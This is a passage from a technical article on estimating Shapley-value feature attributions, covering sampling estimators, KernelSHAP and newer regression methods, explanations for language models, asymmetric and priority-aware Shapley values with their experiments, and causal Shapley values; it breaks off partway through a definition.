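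This covers only the choice of orders. The replacement values are usually sampled too, and running more orders with the same replacement rows does not reduce the error from that sampling. The package that contains *permshap* picks 200 rows at random if the user supplies none, according to its page on CRAN, the main archive of R packages. So even a calculation that goes through every coalition can give different results from one run to the next.

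### Running each order backwards

An easy way to improve the estimate is to follow each sampled order with its reverse. With two coins, there are only two orders, each the reverse of the other, so a single pair gives each coin exactly 0.375.

Averaging an order with its reverse also works for more features, provided that they interact only in pairs. In any one order, the whole interaction between two features goes to whichever enters second. In the reverse order it goes to the other one, so the average gives each of them half, as the Shapley value does. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse then give the exact Shapley values, and SHAP's documentation makes the same point. The condition applies to $v$ and not just to the model, because conditional filling-in can create interactions among three or more features even when the model is a plain sum.

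Averaging over one order and its reverse can give different estimates to features that have the same Shapley value. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three independent fair coins all show 1 and 0 otherwise, and all three show 1 in the input being explained. The first coin to enter raises the expected output by 0.125, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.5, so each coin's Shapley value is 0.875/3, or about 0.292. The order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give coins 1 and 3 an average of 0.3125 each, but coin 2 gets 0.25 because it enters second both times. Correcting this difference requires sampling more pairs.

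Pairs usually help here too, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. They split the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}.$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and for its complement, the features outside it. Suppose feature $i$ joins $S$, and let $T$ be all the other features that are not in $S$. Adding $i$ to $T$ changes the even part by the opposite of the amount that adding $i$ to $S$ does. The Shapley formula gives $S$ and $T$ equal weight, so these changes cancel. In a random sample of orders they cancel only approximately, which leaves noise in the estimate. If $S$ enters before $i$ in one order, $T$ enters before $i$ in the reverse order, so sampling each order together with its reverse removes this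 noise.

A pair takes about twice as much computation as one order, though, and the extra computation could instead be used to draw a second order independently. *Adalina* (2026) studies estimators that sample coalitions instead of whole orders, and finds that pairing each coalition with its complement helps only if $v(S) \times v(N \setminus S)$ is positive on average over the sampled coalitions. Otherwise, pairing can make the estimates worse.

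### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

The other widely used estimator drops orders altogether. Lundberg and Lee introduced it as KernelSHAP, building on a 1988 result by Charnes and others. It treats each coalition as a data point and fits a sum of separate contributions to the coalition values by minimizing

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} k(|S|)\left(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\right)^2, \qquad k(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}.$$

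If the regression includes every coalition, the fitted $\phi_j$ are exactly the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the baseline and the prediction. According to *shapr*, software can use a large number such as a million in place of infinity.

For the two coins, the fit must give 0.25 for no coins and 1 for both, so $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 0.75$. Each coin alone has a true value of 0.5 and a weight of 1/2. Equal credits of 0.375 give a fitted value of 0.625 for each coin alone, which is 0.125 too high. Any other split raises one fitted value and lowers the other by the same amount, which increases the sum of squared errors.

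When there are many features, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random in proportion to their weights and fits the regression to that sample. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, nearly 30% of the coalitions drawn contain exactly one feature or all but one.

In KernelSHAP, each evaluation helps to estimate every feature's credit, whereas in permutation sampling it helps with two at most. KernelSHAP's estimates are biased, as Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) note in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, although the bias disappears as the sample approaches the full set of coalitions. The regression also fits all the credits together, so interactions among some features can disturb the estimates for others. In permutation sampling, a feature that interacts with nothing gets the right credit from the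 first order. Mayer and Wüthrich find that the paired permutation method has a property they call additive recovery, which helps to identify clusters of interacting features, and that paired KernelSHAP lacks it. They also find that permutation sampling has the smaller error for a given number of samples, but one order takes many more evaluations than one coalition, so KernelSHAP may still be the better choice for a fixed number of evaluations.

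*shapr* reports experiments in which sampling coalitions in complementary pairs and correcting their weights matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with only 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

### Explanations that use only one order

A "break-down" explanation is permutation sampling with only one order. It starts at the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time and charts each change until it reaches the final prediction. The chart is easy to read, and its steps sum to the full difference between the average and final predictions. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) notes that this is true for any fixed order.

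For practically every neural network, however, the individual steps depend on the order chosen for revealing the features. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies three rare features, whichever feature the chart reveals last gets about 99% of the credit.

Rerunning a break-down with the same order gives the same answer every time, so it looks stable however arbitrary it is, whereas a sampled Shapley value varies visibly between runs. The simplest check is to try several orders and see how much the steps change. If an analyst has a reason to allow only some orders, sampling works the same way but draws only from those. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws such orders by repeatedly swapping neighbouring features.

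SHAP's software for decision trees also has a shortcut that uses one order. Setting `approximate=True` runs a method by Saabas that "only considers a single feature ordering", according to the SHAP documentation. The order comes from the tree. If a tree tests coin 1 and then coin 2, the output goes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, so coin 2 gets twice as much credit as coin 1. A tree that tests coin 2 first makes identical predictions but gives coin 1 twice as much credit as coin 2. The developers warn that the shortcut puts too much weight on the lower splits.

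### Whether the column order of a table matters

In April 2024, a user asked on SHAP's *Issues* page whether the column order of a data set matters for SHAP values. Column order does not affect the exact values, which average over all orders of the features, but it can change the estimates because of how the software samples.

SHAP's permutation explainer shuffles the features at random, and its older `shap_values` interface uses ten shuffles by default, each run in both directions. Neither this explainer nor shapiq, another Python package, uses a fixed random seed unless the user sets one. The table shows what to expect when the column order changes but the trained model stays the same.

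| Setting | Effect of moving the columns |
|---|---|
| Every coalition evaluated (the default in *permshap* for up to eight features) | None, with the same replacement rows |
| Random orders, no seed | Indistinguishable from the usual variation between runs |
| Random orders, fixed seed | Estimates can change, because the same shuffled positions now belong to different features |
| Random orders in reversed pairs, no interactions among three or more features | None, with or without a seed |
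| One order, taken from the columns | Credit can change, and no amount of repetition averages this out |
| `approximate=True`, same tree | None, because the tree sets the order |

A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but not more accurate. To check whether column order causes a discrepancy, one can run several seeds under each column layout. If the results differ no more between layouts than between seeds, the cause is ordinary sampling error, and sampling more orders will reduce it.

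Separately, changing the column order before training may change the Shapley values by changing the fitted model. A Mathematica user reported such a change in the model in *Observation on Feature Order Sensitivity in Machine Learning Models*. The evidence is a single forum post, but the effect is plausible for neural networks because a moved column gets different random starting weights.

### Newer estimators

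Witter and colleagues combine regression with random sampling in a method called Regression MSR. It fits a simpler function $f$, such as a set of decision trees, to the sampled coalition values. It then computes the Shapley values of $f$ exactly, which is fast for trees, and uses sampled coalitions to estimate what $f$ missed. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f),$$

so only the second term has sampling error, and that error is small if $f$ fits well. To keep the estimates unbiased, the method fits $f$ on 90% of the sample, computes the correction on the other 10%, and rotates through ten such splits.

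With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version's mean squared error across eight data sets was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's, and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that draws every coalition size equally often. Because the squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders, it would need roughly 11 times as many orders to match the tree version. The gain over permutation sampling varied widely, from almost none on a real estate data set to about 800-fold on a health survey. With few evaluations, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP does better.

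In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) instead add terms for groups of features to KernelSHAP's regression, then divide each group's coefficient equally among its members. They prove that KernelSHAP with complementary pairs gives exactly the same answer as the version with all two-feature terms, so adding terms helps only when some of them cover three or more features. The number of such terms grows quickly with the number of features. With 60 features, a regression with all terms of up to three features has 36,050 coefficients and needs at least as many coalitions, while their tests stopped at 20,000.

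Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues avoid this with OddSHAP, which fits only the odd part of $v$ and uses decision trees to choose which interactions to include. Their benchmark compares the methods at about 100 evaluations per feature. The numbers below are mean squared errors and are comparable only within a column.

| | Film reviews, 14 words | Real estate, 15 features | Cancer, 30 features | Crime, 101 features |
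|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.0053 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.00034 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP, up to three features | 0.000080 | 0.00000032 | 0.000040 | – |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.000013 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.00000051 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

PolySHAP's three-feature terms cut the error about a thousandfold on the real estate data but did not reduce it on the film reviews, the only language task in the benchmark. Regression MSR had the lowest error on the film reviews, one-twentieth that of permutation sampling, but it did worse than permutation sampling on the cancer data. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco say that their tests favour Regression MSR because the models for tabular data are themselves built from trees. OddSHAP has the best average rank, but its developers claim the lead only for larger budgets. The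 film review excerpts are 14 words long, much shorter than the inputs that people now give to language models.

### Language models and long inputs

For a document of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single order takes 5,001 evaluations, and each may require the model to write an entire answer. Order-sensitive Shapley values also treat each word's position as a player, which doubles the number of players and squares the number of coalitions.

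The usual remedy is to group tokens, so that a whole sentence or paragraph enters at once. A document with 200 sentences, grouped by sentence, then takes 201 evaluations per order. The analyst loses all detail inside a sentence and can't see whether the model used its word order. Grouping also changes the credit between groups. If coins 2 and 3 in the three-coin game enter as one player, their joint credit falls from about 0.583 to 0.5625 and coin 1 gains the difference.

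*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) first calculates Shapley values for whole documents, then for sentences in the high-scoring documents, and finally for words in the high-scoring sentences. It also saves time by storing earlier answers, because hiding part of the input often leaves the answer unchanged. The method checks in one pass whether the model would produce a stored answer again, and the model generates an answer token by token only when it is new. Together with faster handling of long inputs, these steps cut the time for word-level explanations from hours to minutes, and document-level explanations took seconds.

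Storing the answers doesn't reduce accuracy, because the check is exact when the model always picks its most likely next token. The search from documents down to words can miss relevant sentences. A document with one sentence for the answer and another against it could get a low score, and the method would then skip both. The scoring rule counts only increases in an answer's probability, so a word can't get negative credit, and the credits need not add up to the prediction.

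*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by explaining a simpler stand-in for the model. It stores a numerical representation of the words before each token in the source text. To explain a word in the model's response, it finds the stored entries whose preceding words most resemble the response so far, and their tokens vote on the next word. A coalition is worth 1 if its tokens vote for the word the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. Exact Shapley values for this vote take time proportional to the square of the number of tokens, whereas the time usually doubles with each added token. On two benchmarks for tracing parts of an answer to their source, the method was 11–23% more accurate than earlier ones.

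But these are Shapley values of the vote, and the language model never runs on a reduced text. A token can raise the vote only if it is identical to the word being explained. If a source calls a drug "not safe" and the model answers "dangerous", neither "not" nor "safe" can receive positive credit. TokenShapley may be good at finding where a number or name came from, but it can't show how the model combined the words in its input.

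Learned explainers replace the calculation with a second neural network, trained to output the first network's attributions in one pass. Jethani and others used one in 2022 to estimate Shapley values faster for tables and images. Enouen and colleagues object that such methods need a list of possible outputs in advance, which free-form text doesn't have. Checking an explainer's accuracy on a new input also requires running a sampling method. The explainer may be least reliable on unusual inputs, where people are most likely to want an explanation.

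## Asymmetric Shapley values: allowing only some orders of entry

An ordinary Shapley value gives every order of entry the same weight. An asymmetric Shapley value (ASV) averages only over orders that the analyst allows, or gives some orders more weight than others. Frye and colleagues proposed it as a way to use what people already know about the data. For example, a person's age affects their education but not the reverse, and the ordinary average doesn't take this into account.

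### The argument against symmetry

The symmetry axiom requires equal credit for features that are interchangeable in the value function. Frye and colleagues examine this condition under conditional filling-in, the rule they use for ASVs, where two features are interchangeable only if they carry the same information about the model's output, whatever else is known. If both features are relevant, this is usually because each determines the other, like the coin and its exact copy.

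In that example, the total credit was 0.5 and each coin received 0.25. If someone had set the second coin to match the first, Frye and colleagues might prefer to give the first coin the whole 0.5, because the second adds no information. They drop the symmetry axiom because it rules out this split.

A reviewer of the paper by Frye and colleagues called this argument "a bit circular". It shows that symmetry prevents an explanation from favouring causes, but the question is whether an explanation should favour them. Favouring causes can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In the coin example, the first coin gets all the credit because it enters first, even if the model reads only the second.

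### The definition and the axioms that survive

Let $w(\pi)$ be the weight of order $\pi$. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With $P_i^{\pi}$ again standing for the features that enter before $i$, the ASV is

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v) = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Setting every weight to $1/n!$ gives the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues mainly recommend giving equal weight to every order in which known causes enter before their effects, and zero weight to all others. This doesn't require a complete causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes, an analyst who knows of only one cause can put it first and leave the rest of the order open.

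Asymmetric Shapley values still satisfy three of the four axioms. Efficiency holds because the credits along any single order add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the credits still add up to this total after a weighted average over orders. Linearity holds because each credit is a weighted sum of coalition values. A null player adds nothing in any order, so its average credit is zero.

Frye and colleagues write that ASVs are the only values that satisfy these three axioms, but that result needs a fourth. According to Lee and colleagues, the game theorist Robert Weber proved it in 1988 with the added axiom that a player gets no negative credit if adding that player never lowers the value of a coalition. (This axiom is also called monotonicity, but it differs from Young's.) Without it, some orders could have negative weights. For example, in a game that pays 1 once both of its players are present,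 the order "1, then 2" could have a weight of 2 and the reverse order a weight of −1. Player 1 would then get −1 and player 2 would get 2. This weighting satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, but no set of non-negative weights could produce the same division.

Game theorists had studied these values for decades as random-order values and quasivalues. In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern had worked out the causes-first version for games in which some players can join only after others, giving equal weight to every order that respects the constraints. Frye and colleagues' contribution was to apply the idea to model explanations, using causal knowledge to set the constraints.

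### Causes first or effects first

The analyst can also put effects before their causes. To see what either choice does, recall that any game is a sum of simple games, one for each coalition $W$, which pay the interaction $I(W)$ once all of $W$ is present. In any one order, the whole of $I(W)$ goes to the last member of $W$ to enter. The ASV is therefore

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v) = \sum_{W \ni i} I(W) \times \Pr\nolimits_w(i \text{ enters last among } W),$$

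where the ordinary Shapley value has a probability of $1/|W|$ for every member. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes ASVs in these terms, as a way of dividing interactions unequally. As the coin examples showed, entering later costs a redundant feature credit and gains credit for one that is more useful in combination.

With redundant features, putting causes first therefore shifts credit towards root causes, and putting effects first shifts it towards immediate ones. In the earlier model $\beta_1 G + \beta_2 D$, suppose that the gene $G$ influences the disease state $D$, that both have a variance of 1, and that their correlation is $\gamma$. With the gene first and conditional filling-in, van de Wiel and colleagues find that the credits are

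$$\phi_G = \beta_1 G + \beta_2 \gamma G, \qquad \phi_D = \beta_2 (D - \gamma G).$$

The gene gets credit for its own term and for the part of the disease state that it predicts, and the disease state gets credit only for the rest. The gene's credit equals the total effect in mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, and a patient has $G = 1$ and $D = 2$. The table compares a model that uses only the disease state with one that uses only the gene.

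| Order of entry | Model outputs $D$: credit to gene, disease | Model outputs $G$: credit to gene, disease |
|---|---|---|
| Gene first | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| Both orders equally | 0.25, 1.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Disease first | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Under each fixed order, the attributions match the features that one model uses but not those that the other uses. In the bottom right cell, the disease state gets all the credit even though the model never uses it, because this patient's disease state happens to predict the gene's value exactly.

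### Sex and income in census data

Frye and colleagues tested the causes-first version on census records of about 49,000 people from 1994 and 1995. A network with two hidden layers predicted who earned more than $50,000 with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 76% for always choosing the more common answer. They treated age, sex, native country and race as settled at birth, and required these four features to enter before the other eight, such as education, marital status and occupation. Only one in 495 of the 479 million possible orders meets this requirement.

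Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest ASV of the twelve features, worth about 3 percentage points of accuracy (the average probability given to the correct answer). Sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and weekly hours, all of which the network uses. When sex always enters before them, it gets the credit for the information it shares with them, and they get credit only for what they add. Because the calculation uses conditional filling-in, the large ASV doesn't show that the network responds to the input for sex itself.

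### Testing admissions for unfairness

In their second experiment, Frye and colleagues reversed the causal order. They simulated two sets of college applications, inspired by a dispute over admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Each applicant has a gender, a test score and a choice of department, and 80% of women but only 20% of men apply to the more competitive department. In the fair data, admission depends only on score and department. In the unfair data, it also depends on a referral, which two thirds of men and one third of women have. The referral is not one of the network's input features.

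Men are admitted at a higher rate in both data sets, so the overall rates alone are not enough to tell which data set is unfair. The test allows only orders in which department enters before gender, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. Gender's global ASV was 0.0002 for the network trained on fair data and 0.0105 for the one trained on unfair data, each with an error of about 0.0001.

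An auditor can apply the same test without a causal graph. The test requires lists of sensitive attributes, such as gender, and resolving variables, such as department choice. A resolving variable is one that a sensitive attribute may influence but on which the auditor thinks a decision may fairly depend. All the resolving variables must enter before the sensitive attributes.

The paper's appendix has a mistake in the formulas for the simulated data. In the fair case, the printed chance of admission is

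$$\text{sigmoid}(x_2 + 2x_3 - 1),$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, $x_2$ is the test score and $x_3$ is 1 for the department that most women choose. This makes that department easier to get into, and it admits about 62% of women and 38% of men. The main text has the same percentages the other way round. Changing $2x_3 - 1$ to $1 - 2x_3$ restores them. The printed formula for the unfair data also favours women, by about 55% to 45%, whereas the text has 64% of men and 36% of women getting in. The mistake doesn't undermine the test. In the fair data, gender adds nothing once the department is known under either formula, and in the unfair data, the referrals favour men under both.

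A more serious limitation is that a global ASV measures accuracy, so it can miss bias that comes from the model and not from the data. For example, a department might have equal numbers of male and female applicants, all with a 70% chance of admission, while a network predicts 80% for men and 60% for women. Telling the network that an applicant is a man raises the probability it assigns to the correct outcome by 0.1 if he gets in and lowers it by 0.1 if he doesn't, for an average gain of 0.04. For women, the average loss is 0.04. The two cancel, so gender's global ASV is zero despite a gap of 20 percentage points. The ASVs for individual applicants would show the gap, so an auditor should look at those too.

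It is also unclear how much the asymmetric version adds. Ordinary Shapley values with conditional filling-in can't show that the fair network is fair, because they credit gender for predicting the department whenever gender enters first. Independent filling-in might show it, since a network trained well on the fair data should not respond to gender. One reviewer asked for a comparison with existing methods, but the reply didn't provide one.

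### Time steps entering in order

The third experiment used about 12,000 recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), each with 178 time steps covering one second. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, detected seizures with 98.3% accuracy. Frye and colleagues allowed the time steps to enter in only one order, from first to last.

The global ASVs then have a simple meaning. Let $A(S)$ be the network's accuracy when it knows only the features in $S$. The ASV of time step $t$ is the accuracy gained by adding it to everything earlier:

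$$\phi(t) = A(\{1, \dots, t\}) - A(\{1, \dots, t-1\}).$$

When these are added up, each intermediate accuracy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \phi(t') = A(\{1, \dots, t\}) - A(\varnothing).$$

The total for the first 25 steps, for instance, predicts the accuracy a network could reach if it saw only those steps. Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate network for each possible cut-off, and their accuracies closely followed the running totals. The same reasoning applies to any group of features that always enters before the rest.

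The ASVs fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. Frye and colleagues conclude that the later steps add little once the first 25 are known, but they also say that any other window of 25 steps would do about as well. The early steps therefore get the credit because they enter first, and reversing the order of entry should move the credit to the end of the recording. Some of the contrast may also come from the filling-in rule, because the Shapley values used independent filling-in and the ASVs used conditional filling-in.

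A reviewer objected that a seizure could occur anywhere in the recording, so averages over all recordings reveal little about where the evidence lies. Frye and colleagues answered this objection in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers by pointing out that most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a one-second recording is either all seizure or none. They did not answer another reviewer's question about why it is better to credit the earlier steps. There is good reason to credit them if the network must give a warning as the signal arrives, because the ASVs then show how soon it has enough information. The case is weaker if the network always receives the full second before it answers.

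### Adding preferences to the constraints

Sometimes the analyst has no strict rule about the order of two features but prefers that one enter later, perhaps because it is less reliable. Game theorists introduced weights for such preferences in the 1980s and 1990s, but their version works only when the players fall into layers, with everyone in one layer entering before anyone in the next. Lee and colleagues extended this approach to any set of precedence constraints in their Priority-Aware Shapley Value (PASV), presented at ICML in 2026.

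Each feature $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and a larger weight makes it more likely to enter late. For an order $\pi$, let $\pi_t$ be the feature that enters in position $t$, and let $S_t$ be the first $t$ features to enter. Let $M(S_t)$ be the members of $S_t$ that could have entered last among them without breaking a constraint. The probability of the order is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{|M(S_t)|\,\lambda_{\pi_t}}{\sum_{k \in M(S_t)} \lambda_k}.$$

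As an example, let a gene enter before tumour stage and leave age free. Three orders are possible.

| Order of entry | All weights equal | Age has twice the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, stage, age | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Gene, age, stage | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Age, gene, stage | 1/3 | 1/6 |

With equal weights, every factor in the product is 1, and PASV gives the causes-first ASV. The count $|M(S_t)|$ ensures this. Without it, the formula would amount to choosing the last feature at random from those that could go last, then the second to last, and so on. Age would then come last half the time even with equal weights, and the other two orders would each have probability 1/4.

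The number of allowed orders is usually too large to list, so Lee and colleagues sample them:

1. Start with any order that satisfies the constraints.
2. Pick two neighbouring features at random.
3. If one of them must come before the other, leave the order as it is.
4. Otherwise, consider swapping them. If the new order is at least as probable as the old one, make the swap. If it is less probable, make the swap with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities.
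5. Repeat, discard the early orders, and keep only widely spaced ones after that, because neighbouring orders in the run are nearly identical.

Step 4 is quick because most of the product cancels. Only the candidates for one position change, so the ratio is their average weight before the swap divided by their average weight after it. In the example, swapping "gene, age, stage" to "age, gene, stage" changes the candidate for first place from the gene, with a weight of 1, to age, with a weight of 2, so the ratio is 1/2, as in the table. No swap requires running the model. In tests on artificial constraints, the number of swaps needed grew roughly with the square of the number of players.

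The weights also provide a robustness check that Lee and colleagues call priority sweeping. They vary one feature's weight, here from 1/256 to 256, keep the others at 1, and track the feature's credit. They tested this on the census data with a network like the one Frye and colleagues used. When they entered later, age, sex and race lost credit, as redundant features do, while native country, relationship and occupation gained credit. Native country and relationship changed the most, and marital status and capital losses hardly changed.

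Lee and colleagues also compared a coarse graph, which put four features before the other eight, with a more detailed one that added relations suggested by an AI system, such as education before occupation. The credits changed enough that the researchers warned against relying on a coarse graph.

They then changed the detailed graph one arrow at a time, with 12 deletions and 20 additions. They measured each effect as the size of the change in the whole list of attributions divided by the size of the original list. Most single changes shifted the attributions by less than 5%, but a few critical arrows shifted them much more. These findings are compatible, since the two graphs differ by many arrows. The measure depends mostly on the largest attributions, so a shift of under 5% could still be a big change for a minor feature. Lee and colleagues suggest using the test to find which arrows need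 careful checking.

### Faster calculation

Ruling out orders also rules out coalitions. If education must enter after age, no coalition contains education without age. In an example from *shapr*, a model predicts bicycle rentals from seven features arranged in three layers. Only 20 of the 128 coalitions are possible, so the software can evaluate them all.

For this reason, van de Wiel and colleagues calculate ASVs from coalitions instead of orders. The weight of a coalition $S$ for feature $i$ is the number of allowed ways to arrange $S$, times the number of allowed ways to arrange the features that come after $i$, divided by the total number of allowed orders. In the example with the gene, tumour stage and age, the weights for tumour stage are 1/3 for the gene alone and 2/3 for the gene and age together. KernelSHAP doesn't work here because it relies on weights that are the same for every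 feature. When there are too many coalitions to list, van de Wiel and colleagues sample them and correct for each coalition's probability of being sampled.

*Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that the constraints can make an intractable calculation tractable. The paper considers data in which one feature influences all the others, which have no further links among themselves. Exact Shapley values with conditional filling-in are then infeasible in general, even for a model that uses a single feature. The causes-first ASV avoids this difficulty because the common cause always enters first, and the other features are independent once it is known. Computing the ASV is then as easy as computing Shapley values for independent features. Fast exact methods exist for decision trees in that case but not for neural networks, so the result doesn't help with networks.

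They also have a method for tree-shaped causal graphs, where every feature has at most one direct cause. When a feature enters, all its causes are already present and none of its effects are. Only the presence of unrelated features can vary, so there are far fewer coalitions than orders. A standard test graph called Child allows 741 billion orders but only about 2,000 distinct coalitions per feature on average, and listing them took less than a second. This saving doesn't depend on the model, although the model must still be evaluated for each coalition. When they instead sampled 1,000 orders for a decision tree, the ASVs were off by about 8% on average, with the largest relative errors on the smallest values.

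### How much genes matter in predicting cancer relapse

Van de Wiel and colleagues used ASVs to reassess the common finding in medicine that adding genetic data to a model barely improves its predictions. They studied 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Their best model scored 0.754 on the C-index, which is the chance of correctly predicting which of two patients will relapse first (0.5 for random guessing). Without genetic features, the model scored 0.731, so the genes seemed to contribute only 0.023.

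Leaving the genes out amounts to having them enter last, which gives tumour stage the credit for any information the two share. But the genes probably influence stage, so Van de Wiel and colleagues allowed only orders in which the genes enter before stage.

| Share of the C-index above 0.5 | Shapley value | ASV |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
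| Gender and tumour site | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Total | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Most of the difference between 0.023 and 0.173 comes from counting the shared information at all, since the ordinary Shapley value is already 0.130. The constraint adds the remaining 0.043.

About a quarter of that addition comes from age, although the causal graph doesn't specify whether genes come before age. This may be a side effect of the constraint, because a rule about the order of two features also changes when each of them enters relative to all the others. With only genes, stage and age, for example, genes enter before age in two of the three allowed orders.

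The table's first row combines three kinds of genetic feature: the activity of 500 genes, a standard molecular subtype of the tumour, and a prediction of the tumour stage that another model made from the gene activity. The stage prediction accounts for more than half of the row's gain, rising from 0.025 to 0.048, while the 500 genes rise only from 0.076 to 0.082. That makes sense because the predicted stage overlaps heavily with the stage itself and receives the shared credit by entering first. The size of the row's gain therefore depends on which summaries of the genes the analysts included.

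Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting ASVs causally without further assumptions. A gene that enters early gets credit for everything it predicts, including what it predicts only through correlation. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that ASVs behave inconsistently when some features are effects of the outcome rather than causes.

### Who chooses the order

An analyst can control the result by choosing the order, as in the example of the model that multiplies three rare features. Even for an honest analyst, the right order isn't obvious. Frye and colleagues put causes first for the census data and last for the admissions data, and several reviewers found this inconsistent.

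They have three replies. They admit that complete freedom over the weights was "perhaps too vast to be useful", and offer the causes-first rule as a guideline that removes most of that freedom. They also say that ASVs use causal knowledge but do not supply it, so it has to come from experts or separate causal research. Finally, they say that they deliberately reversed the order in the admissions test, because the test is meant to check whether gender affects the decision by a route other than department choice.

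The replies clarify what each order measures, but they don't give a rule for choosing between them. The meta-review, which summarizes the reviewers' discussion of Frye and colleagues' paper, still lists that choice as an "unaddressed concern". The replies also don't stop someone from picking a convenient order. Suppose the college in the unfair data had recorded its referrals and declared them a resolving variable. Gender would then add nothing once department and referral were known, and its ASV would fall to zero without any change in who got in. Frye and colleagues accept that what counts as fair depends on the law, company policy or the moral views of the people involved. An audit is therefore more convincing if someone other than the model's owner fixes the order before seeing any results, and if the auditors also report the results under other plausible orders.

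Another reviewer asked what an ASV describes, since it gives more credit to a cause than to its effect even when the model has not learned the causal relationship and treats the two features equally. Frye and colleagues answered that ASVs explain something "in between" the model and the data. That may be enough for someone deciding which input to change to get a different outcome, but it is a problem for judging conceptual soundness, because the causal knowledge in the explanation comes from the analyst, not the network.

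## Causal Shapley values: changing how features are set rather than their order

Asymmetric Shapley values (ASVs) use causal knowledge to restrict the order in which features enter. An analyst can instead keep every order and use the same knowledge to decide how to fill in the absent features.

### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. Someone who reads 13°C on a thermometer learns something about the season, but someone who could set the temperature to 13°C would not, because temperature doesn't influence the season. Setting the season, however, would change the temperature.

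The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. Conditional filling-in uses $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the model's average output over cases where the features in $S$ happen to have the values $x_S$. The expression $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ is the average output if someone set those features to those values.

For Janzing and colleagues, setting a feature means changing only its entry in the model's input, which amounts to filling in the other features independently of it. In *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), it means setting the real-world feature, so setting the season also changes the temperature.

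### The definition and a small example

A causal Shapley value is an ordinary Shapley value, averaged over all orders, with the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

It satisfies all four axioms. If the causal graph has no loops and no hidden common causes, the replacements come from

$$P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)) = \prod_{j \in \bar S} P(X_j \mid X_{pa(j) \cap \bar S},\, x_{pa(j) \cap S}),$$

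where $pa(j)$ is the set of direct causes of feature $j$. In practice, the software goes through the absent features in causal order and draws each one given its direct causes, ignoring its effects.

The earlier example of a gene that influences a disease state shows the difference. Both variables average zero, and their correlation is 0.5. The patient has a gene value of 1 and a disease value of 2.

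| Method | Model outputs disease: credit to gene, disease | Model outputs gene: credit to gene, disease |
|---|---|---|
| Independent filling-in, all orders | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional filling-in, all orders | 0.25, 1.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| ASV, gene first | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| Causal Shapley value, all orders | 0.25, 1.75 | 1, 0 |

In the last column, conditional filling-in credits the disease state because knowing it reveals the gene value. Setting the disease state leaves the gene at its average, so the causal Shapley value gives the disease state no credit. In the middle column, setting the gene shifts the expected disease state by 0.5. The gene is credited with this shift when it enters first, but gets no credit when it enters second.

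Heskes and colleagues also split each marginal contribution into two parts. Let $R$ be the features still absent after feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The direct effect is the change from fixing $i$ at its value while the features in $R$ keep their old distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) \mid do(x_S)].$$

The indirect effect is the further change when the features in $R$ respond to the new value:

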